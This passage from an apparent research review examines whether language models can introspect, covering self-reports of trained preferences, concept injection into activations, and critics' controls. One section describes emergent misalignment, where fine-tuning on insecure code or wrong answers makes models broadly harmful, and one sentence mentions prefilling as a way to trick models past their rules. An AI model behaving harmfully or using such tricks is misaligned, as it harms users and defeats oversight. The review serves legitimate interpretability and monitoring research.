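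Binder and colleagues have a stronger case against out-of-context reasoning as an explanation, because the side effects of imitating Claude are much harder to infer from the training examples than a taste for risk is from repeated gambles. But their case is strongest for predictions a model can make by simulating itself, so it does little to exclude that explanation for reports of general tendencies.

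A stored fact about a model's behaviour can be accurate, and for many purposes it would be as useful as a current reading. It becomes misleading when the behaviour later changes but the fact isn't updated, which is when a developer would most want to rely on the model's report.

Imperfect training offers one way to distinguish the explanations. GPT-4o did not learn exactly the weights that generated its examples. Reports inferred from the examples should follow the target weights $T$, whereas reports that read the model's current preferences should follow its learned weights $L$, including its mistakes. If reports $R$ are linked to the learned weights only through the targets, the correlations should satisfy approximately

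$$r_{RL} = r_{RT} \times r_{TL}$$

The reports correlate with the learned weights at $r_{RL} = 0.54$, and the targets correlate with the learned weights at $r_{TL} = 0.84$. If the reports are linked to the learned weights only through the targets, they should correlate with the targets at 0.54 / 0.84, or about 0.64. If the reports are linked to the targets only through the learned weights, that correlation should be 0.54 × 0.84, or about 0.45. The reports' correlation with the learned weights fits both explanations, but their correlation with the targets could separate them.

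The contrast would be less clear in practice. Fifty choices give only a noisy estimate of the learned weights. Plunkett and colleagues also suspect that the model's departures from its targets partly reflect common sense, such as a preference for larger condos. Common sense could shift the self-reports in the same direction, and they would then appear to match these departures even if the model had no access to them.

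*Would this change your answer?* used cross-prediction as a control and found no sign of privileged access. This control is difficult to apply to implanted preferences, because a second model trained on Macbeth's choices would also acquire Macbeth's preferences and would no longer be an outside predictor.

A fairer comparison would give an outsider the 50 choices, either in a model's prompt or as data for a simple regression, to estimate the weights without learning to act on them. The outsider would probably do well, since the choices follow an exact formula with only five unknowns. A correlation of 0.54 is therefore unlikely to beat an outsider with the training data, although it easily beats one with only common sense.

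Researchers also have to measure the behaviour again after each round of training. Blandfort and Pawar found that fine-tuning a model on its own behavioural record can teach it narrow self-predictions but also changes the behaviour being predicted. A report that was correct when the researchers wrote the training examples may be wrong by the end of training.

### Reversing the behaviour

If a model's self-report follows its disposition, the report should change back when the disposition does. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, tested this with emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow fault makes it harmful much more broadly. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 pieces of insecure code. They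 then fine-tuned these models on correct answers or secure code.

At each stage, another model scored responses to 320 prompts designed to provoke insults, stereotypes or dangerous advice. The models also rated themselves on traits such as harmless or harmful. They did this by choosing between two words, giving a number, using a rating scale, or answering an unrelated question in one of two languages, depending on which trait applied to them. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and are averages over the three model sizes.

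| | After the bad examples | After the corrective examples |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia models, measured harmfulness | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Trivia models, self-rated harmfulness | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Code models, measured harmfulness | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Code models, self-rated harmfulness | 0.36 | 0.23 |

The original models' measured harmfulness averaged 0.07. Across all 15 models, including the originals, measured and self-rated harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79. Vaugrante and colleagues conclude that self-reports could help developers monitor models during fine-tuning but could not replace tests of behaviour.

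But the reversal does not remove the original ambiguity, because the researchers produced it through more training. The first set of examples could have taught the models the description "I am harmful", and the corrective examples could have replaced it. Vaugrante and colleagues acknowledge that the models may simply have learned to describe themselves as misaligned. The most informative cases are those in which a model's behaviour does not fully match its training examples.

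The smaller trivia models' self-ratings dropped after the corrective training, but their behaviour remained considerably more harmful than before the experiment. On average, the trivia models' self-ratings fell by 77% and their measured harmfulness by only 39%. The self-ratings seem to follow the latest training data more than the models' disposition.

Part of the gap may come from the scoring, though. The researchers counted only the most harmful of ten responses to each prompt, so a model that was usually harmless could still score badly. Such a model's self-ratings might describe its typical behaviour quite well.

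The trivia models are also weaker evidence because fine-tuning had taught them to answer questions incorrectly. What a model learns about AI assistants suggests they are harmless, so a model could call itself harmful just because it had learned to give wrong answers, and harmless again once it had learned to give right ones. The code models are better evidence because their training did not directly reward false statements. Their self-ratings also rose and fell, but by less.

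### Behaviour that changes without the report

In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) changed a model's behaviour, but its self-report did not change to match. He trained Llama 3.1 8B to avoid garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar in recipes. One version learned to imitate recipes in which a script had replaced each ingredient, for example garlic with asafoetida. Another was rewarded for leaving the ingredients out. When asked what they would use for a dish, both trained versions avoided all five ingredients about 90% of the time, compared with 4% for the original model.

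Agarwal also asked the models which ingredients a traditional chef would use that they themselves would avoid. The original model named an average of 0.48 of the five. The average fell to 0.16 after imitation and 0.07 after training with rewards. Adding 20 examples that named all five as ingredients the model avoids did not restore reporting.

This counts against the idea that training on behaviour automatically produces a correct self-description. It is much weaker evidence about access, because naming the forbidden ingredients requires the model to write words it has learned not to write. The trained models also became less likely to name them when describing other people's cooking. At least one of the five appeared in a professional chef's version of 93% of dishes before training, 36% after imitation and 14% after training with rewards.

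Agarwal argues that the models can still access the relevant information. When asked what it would personally use, a model predicted with 87.8% accuracy whether each ingredient would appear in its recipe, compared with 77.4% for a method that used only how often each ingredient appeared. But the model in this analysis left out garlic only 19% of the time, which cannot be true of the trained versions, because they wrote recipes without any of the five ingredients more than 90% of the time. The 87.8% figure therefore seems to describe a model without the constraint, so it doesn't show that a constrained model can predict its own behaviour.

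A model that doesn't describe its new behaviour when asked may still be able to with help. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an additional adapter that makes fine-tuned models state behaviours they otherwise rarely mention.

In all these experiments, the training that changes the behaviour could also have shaped the report. Morris and Plunkett know of only one kind of experiment that effectively rules this out, in which researchers plant a thought directly in the model's activations without changing its weights.

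## Planting a concept in the activations and asking about it

In concept injection, the experimenter adds a steering vector for a concept such as "bread" to a model's activations and asks the model whether it notices anything. The prompt is the same with or without the vector, so the model can get the answer only from its activations.

The choice of question matters too. A vector for "bread" makes a model more likely to talk about bread, so a sudden mention of bread is weak evidence of introspection. A claim that something foreign is present is harder to explain this way because, as *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* notes, the vector has no direct connection to the idea of an injection.

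### Lindsey's protocol

Lindsey first published the experiment in 2025. He ran it on nine Claude models, of which Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 were the newest and most capable. To build the vector for a word $w$, he gave a model the request "Tell me about $w$" and recorded its activations $h^\ell(w)$ at layer $\ell$, on the last token before its answer. He then subtracted the average over 100 other words $b$:

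$$v_w^\ell = h^\ell(w) - \frac{1}{100}\sum_{b} h^\ell(b)$$

The subtraction removes what the model computes for every request of this form and leaves what is specific to the word. During the test, Lindsey replaced the activations $h^\ell$ with $h^\ell + \alpha v_w^\ell$, trying strengths $\alpha$ of 1, 2, 4 and 8 at layers spread through the network.

In the prompt, the user says they are a researcher who can inject "thoughts" into the model's mind and will do so on half of the trials. The user then asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about. The injection begins just before this question and continues throughout the answer. Lindsey ran 50 trials for each combination of model, layer and strength, using words such as "dust", "poetry" and "volcanoes".

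A separate model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the answers. A successful answer had to be coherent, say yes, name the right concept, and claim to have detected it no later than naming it. The rule about order enforces Lindsey's internality criterion. In one trial with injection at a late layer, Opus 4.1 first denied having an injected thought, then wrote "amphitheaters" mid-sentence where it made no sense, remarked that this was odd, and changed its answer to yes. The final answer was right, but anyone could have reached it by reading what the model had already written.

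At the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. In 100 control trials with nothing injected, it never reported an injected thought, and neither did the public versions of the other models. Guessing could not produce this pattern, because a model that guessed would sometimes report a thought when nothing was injected and would seldom name the right word.

The 20% is a rough estimate. It amounts to about ten successes in 50, with a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points, and choosing the best setting after seeing the results tends to inflate it. Zero false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%.

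Success peaked sharply about two-thirds of the way through the layers. Lindsey computed each vector at the layer where he injected it, so the peak could reflect both where the model represents concepts most clearly and where later layers can best react to them. Injection strength mattered just as much. The model usually missed weak injections, while strong ones dominated its answer, as when the vector for "vegetables" made it write "fruits and vegetables are good for me". Sometimes the concept appeared even in a denial: "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

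### A push towards "yes"

The vectors might simply make the model agree with whatever it is asked, or make it less sure of its default "no". Lindsey tested this with 20 unrelated questions whose correct answer is no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment or whether the model gets tired. Injection did not make Opus 4.1 answer yes to these more often.

A subtler possibility is that the vector makes the model inclined to talk about bread, and claiming to detect a thought is the easiest way to bring it up. Lindsey therefore changed the prompt to tell the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. The model could now mention bread whichever answer it gave, but Opus 4.1 still detected the injection on 18% of 50 trials.

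He also injected vectors without any known meaning. Random vectors had no effect until he made them as large as a concept vector at strength 8, and even then Opus 4.1 noticed them on only 9 of 100 trials. At strength 4, reversed concept vectors worked about as well as ordinary ones. The words the model claimed to notice in these trials, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", had no discernible pattern, and Lindsey suspects that the model made them up. So a model may correctly report that something is there but misidentify it.

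Base models, which have had only pretraining, reported an injection no more often when there was one than when there wasn't. Lindsey concludes that post-training is key to detecting injections. It may help partly by simply teaching models to answer "no" reliably when nothing has been injected, which they must do before a "yes" is informative.

The prompt also affects the results. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without explaining the experiment, injection raised the share of affirmative answers from 20% to 42%. But only 2 of the 50 answers hinted at the injected concept in a way that suggested introspection.

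The successful trials support three of Lindsey's four criteria. The model named the right concept (accuracy), its answer changed with the injection (grounding), and it reported a detection before the concept appeared in its text (internality). Lindsey does not demonstrate the fourth, metacognitive representation, but he argues for it. He argues that a concept can directly make a model output "bread", but that the model must register something about its own state, if only that a concept is out of place, before it can report detecting a thought.

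The grading weakens this argument a little. Lindsey also instructs the grader to accept an answer such as "I find myself being drawn to the idea of" the word. This is close to his own counterexample of a model stimulated to say "love". In most of the successful transcripts he prints, though, the model claims more explicitly to have detected something.

### Three companion tests

Injecting a concept might make a model hallucinate that it has read the corresponding word. To check, Lindsey injected a concept while the model processed an unrelated sentence, then asked it either to repeat the sentence or to say which word came to mind. He counted a trial as a success only if the model copied the sentence exactly and gave a word related to the concept, as judged against nine random alternatives. All nine models scored well above chance, and Opus 4 and 4.1 scored best.

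The concept had therefore not overwritten the text. The answers were accurate and grounded, and nothing in the earlier text revealed them. But saying the first word that comes to mind requires no recognition of a mental state, so the test provides little evidence on the fourth criterion. Lindsey does not find the result very surprising. It was also fragile, because removing the instruction "Answer immediately" from the prompt made the Opus models perform much worse.

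Another test uses prefilling, in which a user writes the beginning of the model's answer. People use this to trick models into breaking their rules, so it is useful for a model to be able to detect words it did not generate. Lindsey asked a model for the word that came to mind on reading a sentence, and filled in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as its answer. When he then asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident.

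Opus 4.1 accepted the word as its own more often when "bread" was injected while it was reading the sentence, and it sometimes invented a reason for the word. Injecting a different concept, or injecting "bread" after the prefilled word, did not have the same effect. So the model's report depended on its activations from before the word appeared, which supports grounding and internality. Accuracy is harder to assess, because the model wrongly claimed to have chosen the word, but the claim fit the planted state.

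Lindsey thinks that the model consults a stored intention. Alternatively, it could reread the sentence and work out whether "bread" would have been a likely response, and the injection would also have altered what it found there. He allows for possibilities between these two. Injection worked best slightly past the middle of the network, whereas the detection of injected thoughts worked best two-thirds through, which suggests that the two abilities rely on different mechanisms.

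To test whether models can control their activations, Lindsey told them to write out a sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about an unrelated word such as "aquariums", and measured how closely their activations matched the vector for that word. The match was stronger under "think" than under "don't think". In both cases it was usually above the level for unrelated words. Promising a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as telling the model to do so. In Opus 4.1 the concept faded before the last layer, while in the oldest models it persisted to the end, as if they were about to output the word. The test involves no self-report, so it doesn't bear directly on any of the four criteria, and Lindsey says this kind of control may not require introspective awareness at all.

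### Injecting only into the past

In Lindsey's main test, the vector stays on while the model answers, so it could influence the wording directly. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues removed this possibility in *Latent Introspection* (2026), using Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. As a transformer reads, it stores vectors for each token in a key-value cache and uses them to process later tokens. The researchers steered the model only while it built this cache for a fixed opening exchange. They then switched the steering off, asked whether the model detected an injected thought, and supplied the start of its reply, "The answer is". The text was identical with and without an injection, so any difference in the next word had to come from the cache.

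They read the probability of "yes" from the logits instead of sampling answers. On a plain prompt, this probability averaged 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. Anyone who looked only at sampled answers would have concluded that the model did not detect the injection.

The researchers then added a document to the prompt. It says that the model can introspect, despite what it may have heard. It also explains how earlier activations remain available through the cache and quotes the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% with an injection, but only to 0.8% without one.

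A text like this could easily teach a model to claim introspection regardless of its state, which would be learned self-description produced on the spot. Qwen-32B's low false-alarm rate shows that little of this happened. The document somehow made the answer much more sensitive to the injection, rather than just making the model readier to say yes in general. On the plain prompt, injection multiplied the odds of "yes" by about 1.5. Applied to the 0.8% false-alarm rate, the same factor would give only about 1.2%, far below the observed 39.9%.

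The same document had very different effects on two larger models. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the probability of "yes" with an injection and the probability of "no" without one. Chance is 50%.

| Model | Plain prompt | With the document |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 50.1% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55% | 88.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.2% | 37.9% |

Llama detected injections fairly well before it read the document stating that it could. Afterward, it said yes in 97% of trials with nothing injected. Its accuracy of 37.9% implies that it said yes in only about 73% of trials with an injection, so injecting a concept now made it less likely to claim detection. The document therefore produced ungrounded claims in Llama, though it had not done so in Qwen-32B.

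Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tried 24 prompts, pairing each of four descriptions of the intervention with each of five documents or with no document. In one description, they falsely told Qwen-32B that they had fine-tuned its weights. The model did at least as well with this description as with the true one, reaching 84% with the document about introspection, so it evidently could not identify what kind of change they had made.

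In another description, the researchers told the model only that they would make some concept "more salient", and asked whether any concept seemed particularly salient. Accuracy ranged from 68% to 84% and was highest when the accompanying document was meaningless Latin filler. The researchers concede that a model could answer this question from the concept's effect alone, without detecting any intervention.

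### Controls and a signal that fades

With the accurate description, injection changed the answers to clear-cut factual questions by less than 0.2 percentage points. Answers to four other questions were less stable, including whether snakes have eyelids and whether most spiders have six legs. The correct answer to each is no, but the model's answers were uncertain, and injection raised the probability of "yes" by up to 25.8 points. With several prompts, injection affected these answers more than those about introspection.

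All four come from Lindsey's list of 20 control questions, on which Opus 4.1 showed no such bias. The difference may come from the models themselves or from how sure each was of the answers. Either way, a control question should be about as uncertain for the model as the question about injection. The largest shift on the introspection question, 39.1 points, was still larger than the shift on any of these four.

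Averaged over 16 prompts, random noise of the same size as the concept vectors raised the probability of "yes" by 0.24 percentage points, compared with 21.1 for real concepts. Qwen-32B is therefore not responding only to the size of the disturbance.

To see where the response arises, the researchers used the logit lens, which treats a middle layer's activations as if they came from the last layer and converts them into word probabilities. They injected concepts at layers 21 to 42 of 64. A difference between injected and ordinary trials first appeared at about layer 48 and was largest around layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" approached 100% on injected trials. It then fell steeply in the last two or three layers. Lederman and Mahowald saw much the same rise and fall in two other open models.

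Post-training may have taught the model not to claim unusual abilities, or pretraining may have made such claims improbable for an AI assistant. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also suggest distribution shift as a cause, since a question so unlike anything in training could make the model default to a cautious "no". They tested none of these explanations. If the last one is right, models fail the injection test because it is unlike their training, which is also what makes it a good test.

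### Measuring how much the model can identify

Detecting that something is present requires less information than identifying it. To test identification, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected one of nine concepts (cats, bread, love, fear, death, truth, creativity, programming and music) and asked the model to choose it from a numbered list. They shuffled the list between trials, so a bias toward saying "love" would not by itself produce the right number.

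Simply counting correct answers would be misleading, because the model had favourites. With the accurate description and the document about introspection, it picked "programming" 99.7% of the time when that was the injected concept, but also 43% of the time on average over all nine. Mutual information corrects for this. If $P(i,j)$ is the probability that the researchers inject concept $i$ and the model picks concept $j$, then

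$$I = \sum_{i,j} P(i,j)\,\log_2 \frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}$$

A model that always picked "programming" would score zero, because its answer would never depend on the injection. The score would be $\log_2 9$, or 3.17 bits, if the model's answer always revealed which concept was present. Each bit is equivalent to halving the number of candidates.

Qwen-32B's answers, read from layer 62, contained 0.61 bits of information about the planted concept with the plain prompt and 1.05 bits with the document. Gaining 1.05 bits is equivalent to narrowing nine candidates to about four. The best of the 24 prompts reached 1.66 bits, equivalent to narrowing the nine to about three. The information dropped in the final layers, as the detection signal did.

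A signal that merely indicates something is unusual can't fully explain this, since it would be the same for every concept. But mutual information is better evidence of grounding than of accuracy, because it doesn't require the answers to be correct. A model that always answered "fear" when "love" was injected and "love" when "fear" was injected would score just as high as one that got both right. Qwen-32B never identified "cats" or "bread", even with the best prompt. When given the document about introspection, it picked "death" less often when that was the injected concept than it did on average.

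Prompts that helped Qwen-32B detect injections also tended to help it identify the injected concept, with a correlation of 0.68 across the 24 prompts, but the larger models showed no significant correlation. Even in Qwen-32B, identification was best with a prompt on which detection was at chance. The concept can persist in the cache and guide the model's choice from a list without the model reporting an injection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues therefore claim "concept-specific intervention reporting" and not that the model monitors its own states.

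They also tried planting a disposition instead of a concept. Using a version of Qwen-32B with emergent misalignment, they either extracted a steering vector for the difference between it and the original model or let the misaligned version build the cache for the opening exchange. The probability that the original model reported an intervention rose by only 2.0 and 0.8 points on average, while the answers to ambiguous control questions moved by 16.6 and 11.9 points. The researchers do not count this as detection. This preliminary result may matter more than the success with "programming" for judging whether a self-description like "I tend to choose the cautious option" is grounded.

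### Later Claude models

Anthropic used injection again in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which mainly studies Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its steering vectors come from a new technique, the Jacobian lens. For each word in the vocabulary, the lens finds the direction in the activations that most strongly pushes the model to say that word, now or later, on average across a thousand varied texts.

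The researchers adapted Lindsey's prompt but wrote the opening of Sonnet 4.5's reply themselves, including the claim that it had detected a thought. With nothing injected, the most likely next word was "elephant". When they injected the direction for "lightning" while the model was reading the user's message, it named lightning, and across 100 concepts it named the injected one in most trials. It did so only at the point in the reply that called for the name, so the vector did not simply make the model more likely to say the word anywhere. Because the researchers had supplied the claim of detection, this high rate measures only naming. It does not show that Sonnet 4.5 notices injections more often than Opus 4.1, which noticed them 20% of the time.

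The study also repeated the test of mental control with harder tasks. While copying a sentence about a crooked painting, Sonnet 4.5 could silently work out $3^2 - 2$. The lens showed "nine" at one stage of the network and "seven" at a later one, and neither word appeared in the text. A concept was represented more strongly in the activations when a model was told to ignore it than when it was not mentioned. Mentioning a concept could also activate it almost as strongly as an instruction to focus on it, which makes some of the apparent control look more like priming.

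Only Anthropic can inject concepts into a Claude model's activations. *LLM Introspection* (Shiller, 2026) reran a year of injection experiments on a wide range of models. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and thinks simpler explanations account for much of what looks like introspection in open models. He therefore thinks researchers with special access to other models need to show that those models are different.

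## Rival explanations of the injection results

Lindsey interpreted Opus 4.1's answers as a sign that the model had registered an injected concept, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues interpreted Qwen-32B's logits similarly. But adding a large vector to a network's activations changes many things at once, so a "yes" could also come from some cruder effect of the vector. Critics mostly test this by keeping the injection and changing the question, because a crude effect should also appear in answers unrelated to introspection.

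### A push on every yes-or-no answer

The vector may simply make "yes" more likely, whatever the question. If so, a question whose answer is plainly no should move as much as the question about injected thoughts. The logits show such a movement most directly. For a question $q$, let

$$L_q = z_{\text{yes}} - z_{\text{no}}$$

If "yes" and "no" are the only likely answers, the probability of "yes" at temperature 1 is $1/(1+e^{-L_q})$. When $L_q$ is negative, the model is more likely to answer "no" than "yes".

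Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, measured this in Llama 3.1 8B. They told the model that they might inject a thought at a sentence such as "The door opens slowly", added a concept vector only on that sentence's words, and asked whether the model had detected anything. Without an injection, $L$ was −3.96, which corresponds to about a 2% chance of "yes". The strongest injection at the lowest layer raised $L$ by 3.19. After correction for the model's initial preference for "no", the model's apparent accuracy was 97.3%, compared with 50% for guessing.

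They then made the same injections but asked factual questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, and $L$ rose by 3.22. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the shifts on the two kinds of question correlated at 0.999 and differed by an average of 0.01 logits, which leaves no effect to attribute to introspection.

Despite the 97.3%, the model would usually have answered "no" even after the strongest injection, when $L$ was about −0.77, a 32% chance of "yes". When the injection came in the second half of the network, the apparent accuracy stayed near 50%. Opus 4.1 answered "yes" in its output and did best with injections two-thirds of the way through the network, so this result doesn't directly explain its answers. Hahami and colleagues leave open whether introspection appears only in larger models or whether the tests of larger models need stricter controls.

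They also devised two tests in which a push towards "yes" wouldn't help the model. In one, the model had to say which of ten sentences contained the injection. It chose correctly up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. In the other, the researchers injected a concept into two sentences at different strengths, and the model picked the stronger injection up to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They moved the injection through all ten positions in the first test and swapped which sentence got the stronger injection in the second, so a bias towards certain sentence numbers can't explain the results. Both abilities disappeared when the injection came after about layer 10 of the model's 32.

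Their explanation involves attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier words. They injected a concept into one of five sentences at layer 2. At layer 3, all 32 attention heads (the units that compute attention) increased their attention most to the injected sentence. The right answer then formed between layers 4 and 20, while the network gradually damped the disturbance. A late injection leaves too few layers for this process.

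Hahami and colleagues call this partial introspection, and say that it uses the same mechanisms as ordinary reading. A sceptic could explain the result without introspection. The injected sentence may just stand out, as a sentence in capital letters would, and a model that has to name a sentence may name whichever stands out. Hahami and colleagues could settle this with a control like their own factual questions, by asking which of the ten sentences the model likes best and checking whether it tends to pick the injected one then too.

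### A drift towards uncertainty

Lindsey tested whether injection biases Opus 4.1 towards "yes" by asking it 20 unrelated questions, and injection did not make it answer yes more often. But he counted only the model's answers, which can stay the same even when the logits change a lot.

Suppose an injection raises $L$ by 4 on every question. A factual question that starts at −10 moves to −6. The odds of "yes" grow about 55-fold, but its probability rises only from 0.005% to 0.25%, so the model still almost always answers "no". If the question about injected thoughts starts at −2, the same shift takes it to +2, and the probability of "yes" rises from 12% to 88%. Anyone who counted only the model's answers would conclude that the injection had affected only the question about injected thoughts.

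A researcher who repeated the experiment on 14 open models from five families therefore compared logits. If $\Delta L$ is the change in $L$ that an injection causes, the score is

$$S = \Delta L_{\text{detection}} - \Delta L_{\text{factual}}$$

In the example above, $S$ is 4 − 4 = 0. A model that really detected injections should have a clearly positive score. Across 50 concepts, seven depths and five strengths, the mean score was +0.013, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.138 to +0.163.

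The scores behind this average vary greatly between models. A Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters scored +4.14 and a 3-billion Llama model scored +3.27, while a 7-billion OLMo model scored −2.79 and a 32-billion Qwen model scored −2.83. The confidence interval is also too narrow to support a claim about models in general. If the 14 models are treated as a sample, the spread of these four scores alone implies an interval of at least about ±1.

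The best predictor of a shift was how sure the model had been without the injection. Confident answers of "no" moved towards "yes", and uncertain answers moved less. In a simplified version, injection shrinks every preference by the same fraction $k$:

$$L' = (1-k)\,L$$

With $k = 0.4$, a factual question at −10 moves to −6 and a detection question at −2 moves to −1.2. The score is then 0.8 − 4 = −3.2, although both values shrink by the same 40%. If the two starting values were swapped, the score would be +3.2. A large score in either direction may therefore reflect only which question started with the more confident "no".

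The researcher tested this by reversing the questions. The model now had to say whether the trial was a control with no injection or, in a separate question, whether the Earth is round. A general push towards "yes" would strengthen a confident "yes", whereas a drift towards uncertainty would weaken it. The averages for individual models were again mixed, but the pattern across questions was fairly clear, with confident "yes" and "no" answers both moving towards uncertainty.

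The main reply is that in these experiments the vector stayed on while the model answered, so it could act directly on the choice between "yes" and "no". Pearson-Vogel and colleagues switch it off before asking the question. They can also point out that Qwen-32B's answers carried information about which concept was present, and neither a push towards "yes" nor a loss of confidence would produce that.

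The second part of this reply seems stronger than the first. Switching the vector off removes its direct effect on the answer, but the disturbance remains in the cache. In their own experiment, this disturbance still changed the answers to uncertain factual questions considerably.

A drift also can't explain probabilities of "yes" above 50%, because it shrinks the preference for "no" towards zero without reversing it. In the late layers of Qwen-32B, the probability of "yes" approached 100%. Lederman and Mahowald found evidence against a general drift in two much larger models. When they injected concepts before factual questions that the models normally answered with "no", the logits in most layers either stayed the same or moved further towards "no".

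### Absurd questions in the same format

Asking a model whether the Earth is flat differs from asking it about an injection in many ways besides the subject. In the injection test, a researcher claims to have a strange power over the model, says they will use it on half of the trials, and asks whether they are using it now. The vector could make a model go along with this kind of story without making it agree to everything.

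Lederman and Mahowald tested this after repeating Lindsey's experiment on Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. With nothing injected, neither model reported a thought, in 30 and 50 trials respectively. With an injection at the best layer, Qwen reported a thought in 53.9% of its coherent answers and Llama in 31.7%. Injection hardly changed the answers to ordinary factual questions. An odd exception was "Do you have a special interest in fruits?", to which Qwen answered yes 22.7% of the time under injection.

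They then kept the format and changed the claim. In one version, they told the model that the researcher can give it the feeling of having hands and does so on half of the trials. In another, they told it that Donald Trump injects thoughts into a cow. With a strong injection at layer 30, Qwen answered yes 29% of the time when asked whether it could feel its hands, and 16.3% of the time when asked whether Trump was injecting thoughts into the cow. It answered yes to the real question roughly 30% to 60% of the time in this range of settings. The real question always got more yes answers, but a considerable share of them could have come from the format alone.

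Lederman and Mahowald note that the model was more likely to affirm something an experimenter can do than something impossible, and consider this consistent with genuine access. It is equally consistent with the injection disrupting the model so that it tends to say "yes", more often to plausible claims. A better control would be a claim that is plausible but false. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues in effect ran one when they falsely told Qwen-32B that they had fine-tuned its weights. The injection made the model report this false claim at least as reliably as it reported the truth.

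In another control, Lederman and Mahowald showed Qwen a transcript in which a researcher asks a different model about injected thoughts, and asked whether that model had received one. The transcript gave no clue. Yet at many of the layers where they injected a thought into Qwen, it said yes about the other model as often as about itself. Zakharova's test of a report about oneself was whether it leaves room for the question "but is it mine?", and Qwen's reports at these layers do.

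Qwen reported injections at layers 20 to 35 much more often in itself than in the other model. In an earlier version of their paper, Lederman and Mahowald took this gap as evidence of direct access rather than an inference that would work for any model. They have since lost confidence in that reading, because the prompt about the other model included a transcript and was much longer. When they rewrote the long prompt to be about Qwen itself, reports at these layers fell about as low as they had for the other model. Yes answers were much more common with a short prompt about another model, called "Chat", though often still below the rate for Qwen itself.

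An inference would still have some value. Singh and colleagues mention the philosopher Peter Carruthers, who holds that people know their own minds by the same kind of inference they use to understand other people's. But that standard is easier to meet, and Singh and colleagues do not think it is what people mean when they claim that models have introspective awareness.

### Noticing something without knowing what

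A model that detects the injection may register only that something is unusual, and then name the right concept merely because the vector makes that concept likely to come up. Lederman and Mahowald call this content-agnostic detection. This explanation predicts that the model's wrong guesses will reflect what it says by default and be unrelated to the injected concept.

Qwen named a specific wrong concept in 4,733 trials, and in 74.8% of them the concept was "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. The word seems to be a default for Qwen, since without an injection the model gives "apple" a 97% probability when asked to "Name a word". Llama gives it 0.01% on the same request, so its frequent "apple" guesses remain unexplained. Qwen's other wrong guesses were on average more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts.

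The lenient grading weakens the argument from wrong guesses. The grading model had instructions to be very lenient and to accept any related concept, such as "snow" for "cold". A guess could count as wrong only if it had no clear connection to the injected concept, so the wrong guesses were expected to be unrelated. The low rate of right answers is better evidence. Even with lenient grading, Qwen named the right concept in at most 13.9% of its coherent answers at any layer. At Llama's best layer the figure was 12.9%, or about four in ten of the injections it reported.

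Three further experiments separate detecting from naming:

- **A visible hint.** The researchers changed the model's opening "Ok." to the injected concept, for example "Bread." This raised Qwen's rate of correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points and its rate of detection by up to 11.4. With nothing injected, the stray word never led either model to report a thought.
- **Stopping early.** When the researchers switched the vector off at the end of the user's message, Qwen reported injections about as often as before but mentioned the right concept much less.
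- **Timing.** Qwen's wrong guesses came about 12 words into the answer. Correct ones came later, after about 15 words for injections at layer 20 and 43 words for injections at layer 35. The claim to have detected something was often clear from the first word.

The timing suggests that the model says "apple" first unless the injected vector has had time to change its answer. The early-stopping results are more mixed than the summary suggests. Mentions of the right concept fell for injections at layers 50 to 90, but not significantly for layers 20 to 40, which include the layers where Qwen's reports about itself looked most credible. This may be because Qwen seldom named the right concept at those layers even without early stopping, so mentions had little room to fall.

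The test of 14 open models supports Lederman and Mahowald in another way. The researcher asked each model whether it detected a thought about a named concept, and injected either that concept or a very different one. A model that registered the content should have been more likely to say yes when the named and injected concepts matched. None of the models showed a significant difference.

The best evidence on the other side comes from Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, who found that Qwen-32B could partly pick out the injected concept from a list after they had switched the vector off. Lederman and Mahowald accept that the injection's effects persist, but reply that a concept can remain in the cache and become a likelier choice without the model recognizing it as injected. Someone who has just overheard the word "love" may pick it from a list for much the same reason. On this reading, the choice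 from the list is grounded in the model's internal state, but the claim to have detected an injection rests on a different, vaguer signal.

Lederman and Mahowald compare the result to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, who correctly sense that something is going on but invent an explanation of what it is. They still call this introspection, though it would be a limited kind. A developer who had accidentally changed a model's behaviour would learn from the model that something was unusual, but would get an invented answer, such as apples, about what it was.

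### Injections and prompts that push a concept

Singh and colleagues ask whether the models detect injections or only unusual situations. In Lindsey's experiment, "someone altered my activations" and "my current state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. The image classifier that told moons from stars by their location had the same problem, and the remedy in both cases is to test on examples where the two rules give different answers.

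Singh and colleagues added "gaslight" trials, which introduce a concept through the prompt without injecting anything into the activations. The user's message opens with about 18 lines of text such as "You are obsessed with apples" and "The answer to everything is apples", then describes the injection experiment as usual.

At first the models could choose only between reporting an injection and reporting none. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern of few false alarms and a fair number of detections, but they also labelled many of the gaslight trials as injections. Gemma 3 27B claimed an injection on 48.5% of the gaslight trials, compared with 10.9% of the injection trials and none of the control trials.

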